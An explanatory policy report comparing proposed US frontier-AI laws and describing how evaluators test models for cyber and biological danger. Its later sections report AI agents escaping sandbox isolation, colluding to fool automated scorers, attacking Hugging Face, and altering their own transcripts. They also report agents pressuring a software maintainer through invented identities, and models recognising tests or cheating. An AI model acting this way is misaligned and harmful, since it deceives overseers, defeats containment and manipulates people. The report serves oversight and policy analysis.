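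An auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. If Heron's developer had revenue of $3 billion, it would need the audit but not the verification, and it could pass the audit by faithfully following a poor framework.

The revenue tests leave a larger gap because a developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending figure to enter a higher tier, according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. A start-up that had raised $20 billion, spent most of it on training and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. If it used its model only inside the company, it would not have to publish a release report either. Commerce could still issue an emergency order against the start-up, but would have few routine reports to help it recognize the need for one.

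Large developers would also have to register. The bill forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's owners, offices and contacts, so the requirement resembles a licence but does not depend on the safety of the company's models. The bill's nearest equivalent to a safety standard is its requirement that the framework state the developer's risk thresholds. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the company would choose the thresholds and decide whether to sell a model that crossed them.

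The sponsors see this restraint as a strength. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that Congress must keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defends concentrating on a handful of companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, gives a more technical defence in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should create a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes instead of writing fixed rules.

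Freedman is right that a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. But an agency can revise a standard by regulation without going back to Congress, which offers an alternative to both fixed rules and private judgement. The July bill directs the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year.

The bill also narrowed the preemption clause, which would still bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office lists frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and power to regulate how people use AI.

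### A shutdown bill and the stalled Senate talks

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would let Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns. It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill to a cyber incident that month involving a rogue OpenAI model.

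The shutdown capability covered by the Lieu and Moran bill would support any of the testing schemes, because an agency's shutdown order is useless if the company has no way to carry it out. But the bill can't replace testing, because an agency that has never examined an AI system would have to wait for it to do something alarming before ordering a shutdown.

Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill as early as the following week. Three months later, the only bipartisan proposal among the leading frontier AI bills was a House draft.

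The most likely reasons for the delay are the disputes that had already divided people over the House bills. Senators were debating a duty to take reasonable steps, which would leave companies to decide what was reasonable, at least at first. On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders in a letter, published by ARI (2026), that this kind of approach was not enough. The groups asked Congress to require binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and to let states go further. It would have been hard to persuade senators who wanted light rules and a single national standard to support a bill that met those demands. Then, on September 29, the White House accord gave reluctant senators a voluntary alternative to cite.

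On October 7, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) announced another Democratic plan, Cantwell's six principles for legislation and executive action. The framework is not a bill and imposes no duties, but Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Cantwell would normally become the committee's chair. A separate Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model, compared with the 30-day review window in Trump's June order.

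### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own confidential bill, which Politico obtained and published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

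The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The July FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures but lists more causes, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and a model committing what would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. The draft would also preempt some state laws.

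An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had openly advocated since June, and called them sensible policies for Congress to act on. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He says it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation.

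The claim about today's law depends on whether Commerce's export powers would survive a court challenge. If they would, replacing them with a narrow blocking power would weaken the government's position. Otherwise, the draft would give officials a lawful power in place of a doubtful one. The July FRONTIER Act raises the same problem, because its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

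### Prior approval, federal standards or an emergency power

By early December the three leading proposals were Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues note that none of them overrides stronger state laws, which removes the objection critics had raised to the House bills since June. It is also why Obernolte, previously Trahan's partner, has so far not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

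The three bills would treat Heron very differently. Under MONITOR, a private verifier would assess the model, and the developer could not release it until the government approved. The developer would have to make the case for release and bear the cost of any delay. Unless the law sets a deadline for decisions, an understaffed office could keep a harmless model off the market by not getting to it.

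SAFE would have Commerce set safety standards that every covered model must meet. Government evaluators working inside the company would test Heron before the company's engineers could use it widely, and the Secretary could block Heron's release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. The developer would know the standards in advance, and if the Secretary blocked Heron for failing to meet them, the Secretary could tell a court which requirement it had failed. It would be harder for the Secretary to defend blocking a model that met every standard but still seemed too dangerous.

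The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. A private verifier would judge Heron's safeguards, and the government would intervene only if the model were dangerous enough to block. Suppose the verifier found the rewording that gets past Heron's biology filters and thought an attack was possible but not imminent. Under the July version, the verifier would include that finding in a report with recommended corrections. Commerce could not use its emergency power to block Heron, because that power requires a present or impending catastrophic risk.

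A private company may do the testing whether or not the government has to approve the result. MONITOR combines private testers with the strictest control over release. It would require Commerce to decide on every covered model, while FRONTIER would require such decisions only in emergencies. For a small office in an existing department, how often it must make these decisions could matter more than who runs the tests.

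In September, Schiff (2026) argued for mandatory rules in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that Congress had failed on social media and foreign interference online, where it left technology companies to regulate themselves. He called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and said that only legislation could require every company to have them.

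Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could answer Conner's complaint about secrecy by making the approval criteria public and letting developers appeal. It would not settle his worry about favouritism, because a government that approves every release has more chances to favour some developers than one that can step in only in an emergency. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act would add that each extra week of review delays American developers relative to their competitors.

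SAFE's sponsors say their bill gives companies clear rules as well as constraints. In the press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy, a Utah Republican, argues that developers of the most powerful systems should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. She also welcomes the room the bill leaves for Utah's own safeguards. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company could face a claim for damages even if Commerce had not objected to the release.

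The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without people. They count this as a strength and call SAFE the strongest of the three bills. It would also be a major new power for a centre that currently can't make a company send it a model. Limiting capability growth requires a measure of capability that developers, evaluators and eventually judges would accept, and a dispute over that measure could delay enforcement for years.

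### When the duties would begin

These bills will lapse if they have not become law when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their supporters would then have to introduce them again. SAFE is still a discussion draft. When its sponsors published an outline on November 19, Beyer said they wanted comments from experts and were working with the relevant committees.

Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. Even if the new Congress acted quickly and passed it in June 2027, the main duties would not start until December 2028. Heron's developer plans to launch within two months of finishing training, so it could release Heron and probably several successors before any federal evaluator had the right to examine them. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

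Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because Commerce would have to hire evaluators and complete a public rulemaking before it could hold anyone to its standards. The verification duty in the July FRONTIER Act would arrive no sooner in practice, even though the Act gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to write the main rules. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from the day Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. That year would not start if no firm qualified for a licence. If Commerce used its full 180 days and issued a licence the same day, the deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment, and the first report could follow six months later.

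SAFE would fill part of the gap by letting the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. But during those first 18 months, the Secretary would depend largely on CAISI's voluntary agreements to find out which models were dangerous. A developer that expected a bad result might hesitate to share its model, since the same department could use that result to stop the release.

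## How government evaluators would test a model before release

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), have tested frontier models since 2024. Their published work shows what a federal test of Heron would probably involve, from the first notice of a release to the retest after a fix.

### Notice and access

Under voluntary agreements, the developer decides when to tell evaluators that a release is coming, which can leave them little time to test. AISI ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest hacking test from November 10 to 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and AISI published its results on December 1, about two weeks after the launch.

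AISI could not have insisted on more time. It has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A US statute could require Heron's developer to notify the agency when training ends, which would give evaluators most of the two months before the planned sale.

The evaluators then need the model, in one of three forms:

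- With ordinary access, they use the version that customers will get, with its filters running. This shows what a member of the public could obtain.
- With safeguards off, the developer disables the filters that screen requests and answers. This shows what Heron could do for someone who had found a way round them.
- With the weights, evaluators hold a copy of the model itself. They can retrain it, study its internal activity and run it on government computers, as a thief with a stolen copy could.

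Heron's evaluators would want at least the first two, because the difference between their results shows how much the model's safety depends on its filters. If Heron without filters can guide a novice through making a pathogen, one effective jailbreak is enough to make the product dangerous.

Weights are harder to get, since a leak would give away the company's main asset. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them, but evaluators who rely on the public download can only test a model after its release. CAISI has evaluated several open-weight models from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and it needed no permission from their makers.

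### Choosing the risks, and the need for secrets

NIST's web page for CAISI, now officially the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" on which the centre concentrates. AISI works on similar risks and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025.

Evaluators would test Heron on biology first. They could start with written questions, which are quick to run but show only what the model knows. To find out whether that knowledge helps anyone, they would need an uplift study. They might recruit novices, give half of them Heron and the other half a search engine, set both groups the same harmless laboratory tasks, and compare how many each group completes. Such a study takes far longer than a set of questions, and the government has not settled how to run one. CAISI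 asked for comments on a draft method in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, and is accepting them until February 22, 2027.

CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, although its partner agencies have classified knowledge. AISI says government evaluators have an advantage over private ones because they can use national-security knowledge in their tests. Evaluators can do much of the hacking and biology testing with public material, but they may need classified files to judge a model's answer about a past weapons programme.

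Nuclear weapon design depends almost entirely on secrets. A model might confidently describe a warhead component, and only someone who knows the real design could say whether the description was right. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories employ such people. The laboratories could not show the developer the correct answers, because even confirming that an answer is correct would reveal a secret. Heron's developer might therefore receive a poor result with little explanation, and would have to fix a flaw it was not allowed to see.

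Classified test questions also complicate access, because the laboratory can't send them to a company's ordinary servers and the company doesn't want to hand over its model's weights. The company has to either move the weights to a classified government computer or build a secure facility and employ cleared staff.

One of the US Department of Energy's public testing platforms, Mjölnir, lets utilities and their suppliers measure how easily an attacker could manipulate a model or extract information from it, according to the department. A second, Stormbreaker, can make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails, a method the department calls limit discovery. These tools would suit a mandate that defined high risk by use, such as running a power grid, but evaluators would learn little from them about Heron's knowledge of viruses.

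### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model's first answer is a poor guide to what it can do with help. Evaluators therefore give it tools and more time, try different instructions, and repeat the task. This process is called elicitation.

AISI's hacking tests show how much this matters. They use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small company. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI let these models use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

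An evaluator who stopped at a tenth of that budget could have reached a lower estimate. AISI says in a blog summary of another study that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A mandate that required testing without setting a minimum budget would give a developer an incentive to argue for short runs that use little computing power, a limit that a criminal group or a foreign government would not face.

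Tests can also overstate danger. In an earlier comparison of models, AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that nobody had been defending the network. A real company's security team might have caught the attack before the model completed it.

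### From a score to a retest

Evaluators need a threshold to turn scores into a decision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by mainly Chinese institutions and companies with some foreign contributors, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Otherwise the developer and the agency will argue about where to set the threshold after both have seen the model's scores.

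OpenAI's internal rules contain one such threshold. Under these rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Competent testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target hardened.

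OpenAI applied this threshold cautiously to GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. It said it could not rule out the Critical level because early results were so strong, and that was enough to trigger extra precautions. A statute would have to choose between this approach and requiring the government to show that a model has crossed the threshold. The choice matters most for a model like Heron, whose test results might be alarming but inconclusive.

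The Critical finding delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI strengthened the model's safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that Astra then refused 91.5% of the jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's own cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twelve different jailbreaks would have roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one worked.

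Government evaluators would send their findings to the developer and test the model again after the developer made changes. The second test has to include new attacks. If the evaluators told Heron's developer about the rewording that defeats its biology filters, the developer could block that exact wording in an afternoon while a hundred variants still worked.

Evaluators can also form different impressions of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, reported that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. AISI's next test suggested that even the best-defended systems might be at risk from the model, though an official who read only Irregular's report might have concluded that they were still safe.

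### The Zero Energy result

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path for models to find, and it follows many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in every time they completed a run. Constantin gives the detailed figures:

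| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

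The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The error makes it harder to judge how the models would have done as true outsiders, but it does not explain why both Astra models succeeded so consistently after finding routes that nobody had planted. AISI considers the result a sign of rapid progress since April and said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

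AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The surprise is partly explained by AISI's estimates of the longest hacking task a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models have improved even faster. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy.

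A test that every new model solves can still show that a model has reached a certain level of capability, but it can't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last. An agency would have to start building harder tests before it knew it needed them. If Congress or Commerce named a specific test in a binding rule, the test could be obsolete before the rule took effect.

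### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

When a model completes a dangerous task, the evaluators know it can do at least that much and possibly more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes this as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A model that fails the task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions.

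Published tests use few runs, which makes the imbalance worse. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. A model that fails all ten of its runs could still, with the same confidence, have a success rate as high as 26%, which would be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The same reasoning shows how much testing it takes to support a strong claim of safety. Suppose that evaluators send Heron dangerous requests with its safeguards on, and count a failure whenever it gives real help. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the evaluators need a clean record that would occur no more than 5% of the time if the rate were p. They therefore solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

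n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below a small value p, evaluators would need about 3/p trials with no failures. If they saw one failure, they would need more trials, about 47,400 in total to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. They would also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because the 95% confidence level would not hold if they kept starting again until they got a run without failures.

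Sending 30,000 short questions to a model is cheap, but a biologist who spent five minutes checking each answer would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Long tasks cost much more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take more than 50 years if evaluators ran them one after another.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 might be too high. If Heron received a million dangerous requests in a year, that rate would produce about 100 harmful answers.

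The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand requests made by rephrasing the same hundred questions provide much less information than 30,000 independent ones, because a filter that stops one version of a question will probably stop the others. People who want a weapon will also look for a phrasing that works, then reuse and share it. Heron could therefore fail on only one in 10,000 test questions but nearly every time for anyone who had found that phrasing on a forum.

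A model that recognises a test might also behave differently than it would with customers, by following rules more carefully, hiding an ability or trying to cheat the scoring. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures meant to prevent this. In July it said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and read records of the model's reasoning, but they can't be sure they have seen its ordinary behaviour. A clean result therefore supports a narrower claim than the formula suggests.

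### Keeping the test contained

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent retrieves a piece of data called a flag to prove that it has broken into a program. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, describes how that isolation failed.

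Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed environment, but all could install software from the same internal store. Some agents noticed traces of others there and began leaving messages by creating folders in the store's cache. Roughly 1,200 agents joined in, sending more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Many had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

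Evaluators would have to close off shared services as well as the open internet, and check that every task has a legitimate solution. If 1,200 agents are sharing methods, their runs are no longer independent trials, and an evaluator who doesn't notice will be far too confident in the result.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to replace the command they had run with a harmless one in the record. METR found such substitutions, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. An agency that planned to block a model based on test logs would need copies of them that the model could not access.

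Government testers have had a similar failure. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept the code.

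These agents reached the internet without breaking out of a sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admitted that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

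AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. A two-month pause is manageable when testing is voluntary, but under a law that forbade release without a government result, it could have delayed every developer in the queue or pressured the agency to approve models it had not fully tested. Congress would have to specify which happens when the government's own laboratory cannot run its tests.

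*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the voluntary guidance on control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, also applies to organisations that evaluate agents. It advises them to secure their monitoring systems and to verify containment before restarting an agent after an incident. A testing statute could require such practices of the government's evaluators as well as of companies.

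### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE draft proposes that government evaluators work inside the company. The model's weights could then stay on the company's computers, and the evaluators could follow the model through training instead of receiving it a few days before launch. They could also check that the version the company sells is the one they tested.

METR's investigation gives some idea of what the work would be like. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned two days, but their first reports raised questions they couldn't answer with the data they had, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them. METR warns that those agents were often unreliable.

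OpenAI agreed to all of this voluntarily and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. They would still depend on company engineers to explain the systems and find the data, so SAFE's evaluators would need the power to demand specific records and to report to Commerce without the company's approval. Private assessors might also be influenced by whoever pays them.

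Even if evaluators worked inside the company, they would still need the Energy Department's laboratories, because a classified nuclear test would require a secure computer.

### Updates and internal use

A test result applies to one version of a model, and developers often release new versions. The article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the earlier version's score on a test range called The Last Ones. The newer version also finished a second range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which no previous model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

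The doubled score is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least that much almost one time in five by chance. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive, as is the change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which cut the median time on Zero Energy by almost two-thirds. A rule that required a new test only when a developer announced a new generation would have missed both.

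Requiring a full test after every change would be impractical, because a company may adjust its filters several times a week. Commerce could instead require short automated tests after each update, and a full test if the scores changed by more than a set amount. Some changes would justify a full test whatever the scores, such as further training on biology data, new tools that let Heron order laboratory supplies, or a large increase in the computing power it can use for each answer. Increasing the computing power doesn't change the weights, so a definition of "new model" based only on the weights would not cover it.

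Developers also use models before selling them. One of the models in OpenAI's July tests was an internal system that METR's report describes only as highly persistent. A test required at public release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened while OpenAI was still running its own evaluations. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

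SAFE would require government testing before internal deployment. But evaluators have to run a model to test it, and the developer has to run it during training, so the law would need to distinguish a contained trial from ordinary work. Heron's developer might have to keep a new version in a sealed environment, with a few authorised staff, until the evaluators had finished a first round of tests. Its engineers could connect Heron to the company's code only after those tests. Otherwise, Heron might spend weeks helping to write its own safeguards before evaluators had tested it.

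## Private verifiers licensed by the government

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft would leave most testing to private firms. Commerce would enforce the mandate largely by accrediting these firms, checking their work and removing those that do it badly. Accreditation is official recognition that a firm is competent and independent enough to test others. Federal agencies already rely on private testers for workplace equipment, radios, military suppliers and aircraft.

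The idea of doing the same for AI is older than these bills. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the objective and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting it. The non-profit Fathom has promoted a version of this under the name independent verification organization (IVO), which the FRONTIER Act adopts.

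### From application to report

The details below come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A June draft would have had CAISI license the IVOs, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the July bill gave that job to the new Under Secretary. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and no longer preempts stronger state laws. Its deadlines and licence conditions may differ from those in the July text.

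A firm that wants a licence must send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and measurements, how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The plan must also name any subcontractors and state the staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. Taken literally, this standard would disqualify every applicant, since no known test can ensure that a model is safe. The Under Secretary would have to accept something like reasonable confidence, and could ask panels of experts on particular dangers for advice.

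If Heron's developer is big enough to need an IVO, it hires one from the licensed list and must give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The company may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. The ordinary compliance auditors that smaller developers use have weaker rights, and a developer can forbid them to copy documents or take notes.

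The IVO decides how often to report, within a minimum, and each report starts a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| At least every 6 months | IVO | Send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time |
| 14 days after the developer receives the report | Developer | Tell the IVO what corrections it has made or intends to make |
| 7 days after the IVO receives that response | IVO | Give a signed opinion on whether the corrections are adequate |
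| 30 days after the developer receives the report | Developer | File the key findings and the IVO's opinion with Commerce, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
| 72 hours after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO | Refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order |

Sending the report to the company and Commerce at the same time is a useful safeguard, because the company can't negotiate the wording before Commerce sees it. The lead assessor must also sign a certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

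If an IVO decides between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has 21 days to file its response with Commerce. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident or to check whether another assessor reaches the same findings.

None of these deadlines depends on a model's release date. If the IVO filed its last regular report on the day Heron finished training, the next would be due six months later, four months after Heron went on sale. A good IVO would look at Heron sooner, since the bill requires "ongoing assessment" and covers internal use as well as release. But the developer could lawfully start selling Heron before the IVO had finished assessing it.

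The bill is also vague about what happens when a developer does not follow the IVO's advice. Suppose the IVO finds the rewording that defeats Heron's biology filters and recommends retraining the model. The developer replies on day 14 that it will block that one phrase, and the IVO says on day 21 that this is inadequate. By day 30, Commerce has an adverse opinion on file. The House text fines a developer that fails to respond or that misleads Commerce in its filing, but it has no clear penalty for declining to make the correction. The rules it requires the Under Secretary to write on "circumstances mandating corrective action" might provide one, if courts read the phrase as covering developers as well as IVOs. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

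### Losing a licence, and protection from lawsuits

The Under Secretary must revoke a firm's licence on any of six findings. These include that the firm's plan is materially misleading, that the firm has departed from the plan in a way that impairs its work, that it has lost its independence, that it has broken its legal duties, and that technology has made its methods obsolete.

The last finding is that models the IVO verified turned out to lack acceptable protection. An IVO can defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer refused to make them. This gives assessors a strong reason to document their concerns. An assessor might even list every conceivable weakness in case one later causes a failure, which would make the reports less useful to Commerce.

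Mandatory revocation is a severe remedy in a small market. An IVO's methods could become obsolete soon after it is licensed if new models beat its tests as easily as they beat AISI's Zero Energy range. If it were one of only two licensed firms, revoking its licence would leave its clients with one alternative, which might not have the staff to take them on. The Under Secretary would be tempted to avoid finding the methods obsolete. A power to suspend a firm, fine it or restrict it to certain kinds of test would be easier to use, but the July text does not clearly provide one. Its verification section forbids IVOs from knowingly making misstatements, but the fines in that section apply only to developers.

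IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed while licensed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The victim couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. If Heron's successor caused a blackout that cost factories $5 billion but hurt nobody, the factories could not sue the IVO, however dishonest its report had been.

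An assessor might earn a few million dollars from a client whose product could do billions in damage, and few insurers would cover that risk. Without immunity, the most careful firms might stay out of the market. But immunity also removes a private check on assessors, so Commerce would have to supervise them more closely.

### Why not let the government do the testing?

In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article about the June draft, Hadfield says that funding CAISI alone would not be enough "because the tests don't exist yet". Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Hadfield expects that compulsory verification would draw investment and talent into the science of testing, most of which now comes from a few small organisations that depend on whatever access developers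 grant them.

King adds that private firms could recruit former engineers from AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and experts from government safety institutes. The firms could pay more than the civil service and adopt new tests without waiting for a public rulemaking. Using competing methods also avoids reliance on a single government test, which every developer could train its models to pass and whose blind spots would affect the whole industry.

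Congress can raise government salaries, which weakens the argument about pay. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft would have let CAISI hire critical technical experts at salaries above the usual federal limits. Recruiting from AI companies also makes independence harder to show. An engineer who left OpenAI last year may know where to look for a hidden weakness, but may also own shares in the company.

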